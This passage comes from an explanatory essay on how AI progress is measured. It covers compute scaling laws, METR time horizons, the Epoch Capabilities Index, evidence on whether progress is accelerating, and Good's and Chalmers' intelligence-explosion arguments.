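In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in chess and four other fields. They collected records of performance and computing power, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
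|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go, since 1990 | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The chess result is close to the 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed that Deep Blue's engineers assumed when they planned their machine. It also agrees with Felten's figures. He puts the historical rise at about 50 points a year, and with computing power growing by 60% a year, that comes to 245 points for each tenfold increase.

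As with search, the calculations needed for weather forecasting multiply as the detail increases. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block gives them eight times as many blocks to calculate. The US weather agency's computing power grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

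Two things that rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other. Thompson and colleagues answer this by pointing to engineers' experiments. Before buying a computer twice as fast, for example, the weather agency can let a calculation that normally takes one hour run for two and see whether the forecast improves. Such experiments are good evidence that computing power helps, but the size of the effect is less certain. A modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at about Garry Kasparov's level, so better algorithms clearly mattered too. When algorithms and hardware improve together, fitting a line to hardware alone attributes the gains from both to hardware.

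Some of the data are also weak. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures for only five models. They had planned to study four oil companies, but two had too little data and a third had success rates that jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. For the fourth, BP, they estimated a gain of 43 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, after adjusting for drilling getting harder as the easy wells ran out. That gain can't continue for long, because three tenfold increases would add 129 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%.

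The records don't settle whether the relationship is logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. The exponents were small, between 0.02 and 0.11. Overall, the power laws fitted about as well as the logarithmic curves, explaining less of the variation in chess (80%) but more in Go (63%). Those percentages aren't strictly comparable with the ones in the table, because they describe variation in the logarithm of performance. Evidence from all five fields supports steeply diminishing returns to computing power, at least in the units people usually use.

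Newer work on language models finds something similar. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best benchmark scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, once later training is done. The scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On models not used to fit the curve, its error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a baseline that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped modestly.

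Ho and colleagues built their ability scale without using dates, yet the best models' scores on it rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year. If effective compute grew 24-fold a year, that is about 0.4 units for every tenfold increase in compute. The logarithmic claim predicts a constant gain of this kind, provided that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability.

### The scaling law for language models

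The best-known evidence about compute and AI concerns pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts) on up to 23 billion tokens of text. When they spent compute efficiently, loss was proportional to compute^(−0.05) over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

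Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required rises with the twentieth power of accuracy. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the formula, each step would lower the loss by only 19%.

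A power law with such a small exponent resembles a logarithm over a limited range. If the loss starts at 3.00, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower it by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26. The resulting losses lie close to a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic compute axis.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but expected it to do so before the loss reached zero. Later researchers included the flattening in the formula by splitting the loss into an irreducible floor and an avoidable part that falls as a power of compute. Pearce and Song (2024) report in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that two analyses of the same experiments put the floor at 1.69 and 1.82, with exponents for the avoidable part of 0.155 and 0.178. Halving the avoidable part therefore takes about 90 times the compute by the first analysis and about 50 times by the second, both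 far less than a million times.

The table compares the old formula with the revised one, using a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.155. Both start from a loss of 3.00.

| Compute | Loss, 2020 formula | Loss, formula with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.14 |
| 1 million | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| 1 billion | 1.06 | 1.74 |

Over the first thousandfold increase, the formulas differ by at most 0.07, so both could easily fit experimental results in that range. After a millionfold increase, the old formula gives a loss below the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 if they leave out the floor. It also describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code by fitting a formula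 with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Researchers also changed their minds about how to use compute. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. It predicted that the compute used for an existing model, Gopher, would have produced a better model at a quarter of the size with four times as much text. The researchers then trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. Pearce and Song trace most of the disagreement to the 2020 study's small models and to its decision not to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary. When they simulated the later study under those conditions and fitted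 a formula without a floor, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, fairly close to the early figure.

An exponent describes only one family of models over the range that researchers tested, according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026). Below that range, where there is too little data to learn much, the loss is nearly flat, and it flattens again near the floor. The exponent also depends on what there is to learn. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calculates that if a learner only has to estimate how often each of a fixed set of symbols occurs, its avoidable loss is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so ten times the data removes 90% of it. For language, Pearce and Song's figures imply that ten times the data removes only about half of the avoidable loss that comes from limited data.

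### Points or odds

Felten's readers objected that linear growth in Elo ratings was really exponential growth in quality. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that one could replace Elo with a rating he called ExpElo, which compares players by dividing their ratings instead of subtracting them. As with the two versions of Rasch's model, the predictions would be the same, but the straight line on his graph would become an exponential curve.

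The program in this example gains 50 rating points a year while its computing power grows by 60% a year. Its odds and expected scores are against an opponent whose rating stays at 2,400.

| Year | Computing power | Elo rating | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 43 | 2,400 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 1,800 | 2,800 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 24 | 79,000 | 3,200 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

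The rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially by 33% a year, and the expected score follows an S-curve. The 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in computing power are equivalent to a fourfold increase in the odds. The odds still grow less than proportionally with computing power, but the returns look less tiny than they do in rating points.

Loss is also a compressed unit, because it averages logarithms. When it falls by 11%, from 3.00 to 2.67, the typical probability of the correct token rises by 39%. Forethought's twentieth power depends on defining accuracy as one divided by the loss, and a different definition would give a different exponent.

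Felten still preferred Elo. Chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and the US Chess Federation's classes of player are evenly spaced at 200 points. This is good evidence that chess players find Elo points convenient, but not that a 200-point gain is the same amount of intelligence at every level. When a reader commented that only the order of players is real and any numbers are arbitrary, Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess. He thought other tasks had a clearer natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong.

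Felten also pointed out that computer chess would soon level off in either unit. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and a game lasts 50 moves. She plays roughly half her games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, she would draw those games and at worst lose the rest, scoring at least 25%, which puts her within about 200 rating points of a perfect player. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that suggests a perfect player would be rated around 3,600, when the best programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500. By July 2021, according to Thompson and colleagues, the best program had reached 3,547. A plateau in computer chess would reflect a limit of the game, so it would be weak evidence that machines had stopped getting smarter.

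The choice between points and odds depends on what somebody wants from the machine. A tournament organiser who wants evenly matched classes should use rating points. A company that pays for every failure cares about how often the machine fails. Going from 99% to 99.9% success cuts that cost by nine tenths, even though the success rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) compares two programmers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. The AI's success rate can't exceed 100%, so the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one eventually disappears as both improve. The other programmer wants the AI to finish the longest task it can with an acceptable risk of error. Task length has no maximum, so the company with more compute can stay ahead indefinitely.

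They also work out how the two goals are connected. If a task takes T tokens and the avoidable loss per token is L, then the chance of getting every token right is about e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the chance of failure is therefore about L × T. Halving that chance for a given task requires halving L, which takes about 90 times the compute. At the same risk of failure, halving L also lets the model do a task twice as long.

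Progress has been much faster than the simple theory predicts. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it takes about 17 months to grow 90-fold. On Ho and colleagues' figures, models' time horizons grow about 18-fold in that time, while the theory predicts a doubling. The theory leaves out reinforcement learning, and it assumes that one wrong token ruins a task, whereas models now correct some of their mistakes. So even if the scaling law for loss continues to hold, the theory may greatly underestimate how much useful work extra compute makes possible.

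In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers the practical value of a hypothetical AI whose error rate halves each year, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Suppose people are wrong 5% of the time, a correct answer is worth $100, and a wrong one is worth nothing. An employer who always uses whichever is more accurate gets an average of $95 per answer in each of the first three years, then $97.50 and $98.75. The error rate falls exponentially throughout, but the value stays flat until the AI overtakes people, then rises quickly and levels off just below $100.

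This is a useful warning against treating a falling error rate as a growing benefit. But Felten's model leaves out price, and a cheap machine can be worth using before it is as accurate as a person. The model also treats each decision separately, though Felten accepts that doing one task better may make others possible, which would increase the benefit. Forethought similarly thinks the value of AI may rise much faster with compute than the usual measures of quality do.

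### From compute to IQ

Some people extend the logarithmic claim to IQ and use it to argue that machines with IQs in the thousands are very unlikely. They compare test results for people and machines. Among people, the chance of answering a typical test question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though the range is 25 points for some questions and 70 or more for others. AI scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. If these two increases are equivalent, ten times the effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

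At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 tenfold increases in effective compute, or 18 years if it keeps growing tenfold a year. Reaching 3,000 would take 58 years, but physical limits would probably stop the growth first. Even a future civilisation that used the sun's whole output to run 10²⁵ times today's computing power would gain only 1,250 points. Data would become a problem much sooner. Chinchilla's recipe uses about 3.2 times as much text for each tenfold increase in compute, so 18 increases would require a billion times as much. People haven't written nearly that much, so most of it would have to come from the machines themselves or from new experiments.

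However, the gain in intelligence from a given increase in computing power is very uncertain. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates roughly one human standard deviation for each tenfold increase, with big error bars, based partly on how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in exams written for people. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so at that rate reaching an IQ of 1,000 would take 60 tenfold increases instead of 18.

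It is also doubtful that human IQ can be converted to compute at all. The cleverest people's brains don't have ten times the computing power of average ones. *scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that intelligence depends on much more than brain volume, including the insulation of nerve fibres, the cells' energy supply and general health. Two people with different IQs therefore differ in many ways, unlike two models that differ only in size.

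Another objection is that benchmarks produce S-curves by design, because their makers choose questions somewhat beyond current models and scores can't go above 100%. The curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving. Supporters of the logarithmic scale reply that benchmark curves are roughly symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but lopsided and very unequal in width on an ordinary axis. That is a good reason to plot compute on a logarithmic axis, but it doesn't show that equal steps along the axis are equally valuable.

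The value of an extra point could vary greatly from task to task. Suppose a small improvement raises a machine's chance of proving a difficult theorem from zero to 1% per attempt. If the attempts are independent and a program can check the proofs, a hundred attempts give the machine a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same improvement would be worth almost nothing on a task the machine already does perfectly. We can't tell from the exchange rate whether a machine 100 points ahead of its human opponents would beat them at almost anything or only at puzzles like the ones in the tests.

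The argument gives a reason to doubt forecasts that extend current trends to an IQ of 1,000 within a few years. But no IQ test defines a score of 1,000, so the number in these forecasts just stands for an amount of compute. We would still have to find out what a machine trained with that much compute could do.

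## How performance on practical tasks has grown over time

The most direct way to find out what extra compute has achieved is to give models tasks and see which tasks they complete. METR has done this with models going back to 2019 and reports the results as time horizons. A horizon in hours is easier to picture than an index score, but it's easy to mistake for how long a model works or how long you can safely leave it alone.

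### How METR finds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact takes 1 minute, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

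METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. The model then attempts the same tasks several times each, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

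Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The curve depends on t and h only through their ratio, so doubling the task length changes the odds of success by the same factor whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one day to two. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the curve is S-shaped.

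For an invented model with a horizon of 1 hour and a β of 0.86, the curve gives these chances:

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

Each fivefold increase in task length divides the model's odds of success by four. We can use this to calculate the task length for any success rate. This model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were also about a fifth of their 50% horizons.

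METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. The model itself is usually several times faster than a person. Repeating a task does not lengthen it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are still a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

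### The trend and its error bars

In their 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, though the researchers thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. They projected that if the trend continued, horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

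Growth since then has been faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If that rate continued, models would complete tasks that take a person a working month in 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

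METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy to measure what models could do. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 in January, but only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. It failed too few long tasks to show the limit of its ability, so its 12-hour estimate has a range from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, equivalent to more than a year of progress at the current rate. METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours on the old tasks as unreliable.

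The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that occasional failures on very easy tasks make its fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the horizons would still grow at the same rate.

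An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose a horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours over 28 months, doubling four times, or once every seven months. If METR had given the longest tasks to people who worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the 16-hour task would have taken the slower group 32 hours. The horizon would then have doubled five times, or once every 5.6 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias with the data METR has published.

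### The same progress on the ECI

Epoch AI bases the Epoch Capabilities Index on scores from many benchmarks rather than on human times. It fits the item response model described earlier to these scores, then stretches and shifts the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The other scores have error bars as well. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 125.8, with a range from 115 to 133. That 18-point range is wider than the best score's current yearly rise of 14 points.

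With three models that have both an ECI score and a time horizon, one can work out a rough exchange rate.

| Model | Release | ECI score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24.2 points and the horizon grew 45-fold, or about 5.5 doublings. That makes 4.4 points for each doubling, so:

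time horizon = 4 minutes × 2^((ECI − 125.8) ÷ 4.4)

Each additional ECI point multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so linear growth on the ECI means exponential growth in the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports. At the 6 points a year that was typical before reasoning models, it doubles every 8.8 months.

The formula can also be applied to GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't used to derive it. The model's ECI score of 166 converts to a time horizon of 38 hours, almost exactly a working week. This is partly luck, because the number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon isn't constant. It was 5.0 from GPT-4 to o1 and 3.6 from o1 to GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, the first rate would give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 28 hours and the second would give 68.

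Two people may thus be describing the same models when one calls AI progress steady and the other calls it exponential. Lewis argues that no existing measure of capability has units of equal size, and that we would need one to say whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall". Lewis is right about the overall shape of the curve, but a sudden change in the speed of progress is easier to establish.

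Suppose the ECI rises by 6 points a year until it reaches 130, and by 14 points a year after that. The formula gives a horizon of 7.8 minutes at an ECI of 130. The horizon grows at a rate of 7.3 minutes a year just before the break and 17.1 minutes a year just after it. Growth speeds up 2.3-fold on both scales because the two speeds are measured at the same level of ability, and any smooth conversion multiplies both by the same number there. The break could disappear only on a scale with its own kink at exactly that level.

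Gradual acceleration can be a product of the scale used to measure ability. The slow progress happens at low levels of ability and the fast progress at high levels, so a scale that stretches the low levels relative to the high ones can make the acceleration disappear.

### Has progress sped up?

In late 2025, Epoch AI first looked for a break in the trend and found that growth in the best ECI score had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in the logarithm of METR's time horizon had accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If one measure converted exactly into the other at a fixed rate, both the dates and the sizes would have matched. Still, both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. Different organisations built them from different tests, so together they are better evidence than either would be alone. The size of the acceleration is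 less certain, and later models have changed the estimate for the ECI. Epoch AI's current figures of 6 points a year before the break and 14 after it imply an acceleration of about 130%, starting in September 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison of curves based on how well they predicted new data. The analysts fitted each curve to the early models only, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added another model and repeated the process. This penalises flexible curves that fit old data closely but predict new data poorly. The best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models included a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep as the other.

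Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems for which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated on training models for those conditions. The other three measures depend mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

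In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve instead of an exponential to METR's time horizons for the 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They found that growth had already passed its fastest point, on 6 June 2025. Their curve's squared error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential, but they warn that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon and they fitted the horizon itself.

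An S-curve of the kind they used grows fastest at half its maximum height. Theirs grew fastest around June 2025, when the best horizons were between one and a half and two hours, so it implied a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as their paper, and even the bottom of its range is 5 hours, so the curve was wrong almost as soon as they published it. METR had explained that such fits are fragile because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

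Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how uncertain the forecasts were, and didn't offer one of their own. They also modeled ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When the first technology levels off, the second takes over, and the combined curve can look exponential for years. In this model, growth continues only as long as people keep finding new technologies. In their fit, the reasoning curve grows fastest in June 2026. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, but they can't rule out one that would begin if the discoveries stopped.

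Growth in computing power could also slow. In their 2025 paper on compute slowdowns, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker note that time horizons and training compute both grew exponentially at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that better algorithms come from investment in compute, and conclude that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, slowing compute growth to twofold a year would stretch the doubling time to 14 months. Under one projection of OpenAI's spending, they find models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

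The newest evidence on speed doesn't fit that assumption well. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If METR is right, algorithms can improve faster without compute growth speeding up to match, at least for a while.

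Most of the published case for the twofold figure comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on which models one includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump in April, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. According to Lorica, the speed-up falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are added, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

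METR also allows for a lot of error in its wider judgement, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, lists two reasons the estimate could be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Anthropic did not let METR publish some of the evidence it saw, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

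The index's scale adds further uncertainty. "Twice as fast" compares points gained at the top of the index this year with points gained lower down in earlier years. If gaining a point at the top takes less improvement than gaining one lower down, some of the acceleration is an artifact of the scale, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect that. The choice of zero doesn't affect this comparison, though it would affect a claim about percentage growth.

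### Must the horizon become infinite?

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially even if nothing else about progress changes. If a machine ever becomes as reliable as a skilled person at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so the horizon would have to start growing faster than exponentially at some point before then.

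This could happen if a machine's errors fell in equal steps and, as in the earlier example of a job with many steps, one mistake ruined the whole job.

| Year | Error per step | Steps completed half the time | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | |
| 2 | 8% | 8 | 26% |
| 3 | 6% | 11 | 35% |
| 4 | 4% | 17 | 52% |
| 5 | 2% | 34 | 102% |
| 6 | 0% | infinite | |

The error rate falls in a straight line, by 2 percentage points a year, but the horizon grows faster each year and becomes infinite in year 6. In the earlier example, where the error rate halved every year, the horizon grew exponentially and would never have become infinite. The argument therefore works only if the errors reach the required level on some definite date, and nobody knows whether they will.

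It also treats human reliability as if it were perfect reliability. METR's horizon is the task length at which a machine succeeds half the time. People fail too, and in METR's largest group of tasks they succeeded in only 286 of 558 timed attempts. A person who makes a mistake on 1% of steps finishes a 69-step job half the time, so an equally reliable machine has a finite horizon of 69 steps.

Redefining the horizon as the longest task on which the machine is at least as reliable as a person would rescue the argument, but the horizon could then jump from zero to infinity without any period of accelerating growth. If a person makes errors on 1% of steps and the machine on 2%, the machine is less reliable at every length, so its horizon is zero. It stays at zero until the machine's error rate falls to 1%, when the machine matches the person at every length and the horizon becomes infinite.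 Real machines may beat people on short tasks and lose to them on long ones, which would make the horizon finite, but it could still follow almost any curve on its way to infinity.

The argument also leaves the date of the bend open. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, used a superexponential curve for the time horizon. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that this curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon that August was 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had also found that an exponential curve fit the data for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one.

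The record since then looks more favourable to acceleration. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four, so growth over the whole period has been faster than exponential. However, two exponentials with a break between them fit the record about as well as continuous acceleration does, and only continuous acceleration would suggest that the horizon is heading towards infinity.

### How practical are the practical tasks?

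The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's graph starts from a flawed premise, because it measures a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes to solve it. METR rates one task, writing code to match payments made in different currencies and time zones, at 23 hours and 37 minutes. The time a person needs for a task can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes a person many minutes, but a calculator does it instantly. Language models have struggled to count the letters in a word, which takes a child a few seconds.

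Human time can still be a useful measure of difficulty even if it is imperfect. METR's curve depends only on models tending to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, which they do on its software tasks. This tendency may be weaker elsewhere, and METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels.

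A model's horizon also depends on whose time is used to measure the tasks. When METR gave some of its own programming jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A horizon of one hour in contractor time is therefore between 3 and 12 minutes in maintainer time. METR suggests thinking of its tasks as work for a new employee who doesn't know the project. The published horizons are much too long for a company to use when deciding whether to replace an experienced programmer.

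Nathan Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are too tidy. A program marks every answer, nobody has to cooperate or compete, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely do lasting harm. He also considers the sample of people small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had tested the objection about tidiness by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is reassuring about the trend, although even the messiest tasks in the collection had answers that a program could mark.

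METR's November update included tasks that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are more like deciding what to research next than checkable tasks are, so we can infer little about when a model could run a research project from a time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks.

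Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that the 80% horizon on the company's real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Four months is too short a period to establish a growth rate, and staff may hand a model harder jobs as it improves. But the data come from real work, and they suggest that the horizon there may be growing more slowly than on METR's tests, as well as being shorter.

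Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so horizons at higher success rates matter too. The hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and its curve puts the 99% horizon at 17 seconds. That last figure is probably too low, since METR's formula tends to make the curve too shallow. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate so far, and METR expects 99% horizons to do the same.

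METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that repeated attempts would only partly make up for a 50% success rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a reliable way to check the answers, retrying could raise the share of tasks it completed from about half to about two thirds, but it would probably still fail the remaining third.

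## Self-improvement and hyperexponential growth

AI already seems to be speeding up the work of its own developers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case, an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

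Most of this argument only requires ranking machines, since we can say that a machine is better than its designer without saying how much better. But to say "far behind", we also have to measure the size of the gap. Suppose the first machine scores 50, and each successor closes half of the remaining gap to 100, scoring 75, 87.5, 93.75 and so on. Every machine scores higher than its designer, but none reaches 100.

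Good also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellectual ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That looks optimistic if the extra money went on computing power, because doubling effective compute adds about 15 IQ points or about 5, depending on which of the two rough exchange rates given earlier is used.

### Where the argument needs a unit

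The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

| Step in the argument | What it needs from a scale |
|---|---|
| There will be AI | Order |
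| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Order |
| Each AI+ can build a successor that is more intelligent by a significant amount | Sizes of steps |
| Enough of these steps lead to AI++ | Sizes of steps, and a way to add them up |

The steps hold only if the machines are not kept from using their abilities by a war, a ban, a lack of interest in building successors or some other obstacle. Chalmers allows decades for each move from one level to the next, so his argument does not require any move to happen within weeks.

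He defines "a significant amount" as δ, the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and whoever built it. He acknowledges that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepts only measures that fit our intuitions reasonably well, and suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. But few people have any intuition about what 100 times human intelligence would be.

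Superintelligence can be defined without a unit of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues define it as, at a minimum, reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. This definition only requires comparing the system's results with the experts' results. It is harder to describe the size of each improvement along the way without a unit.

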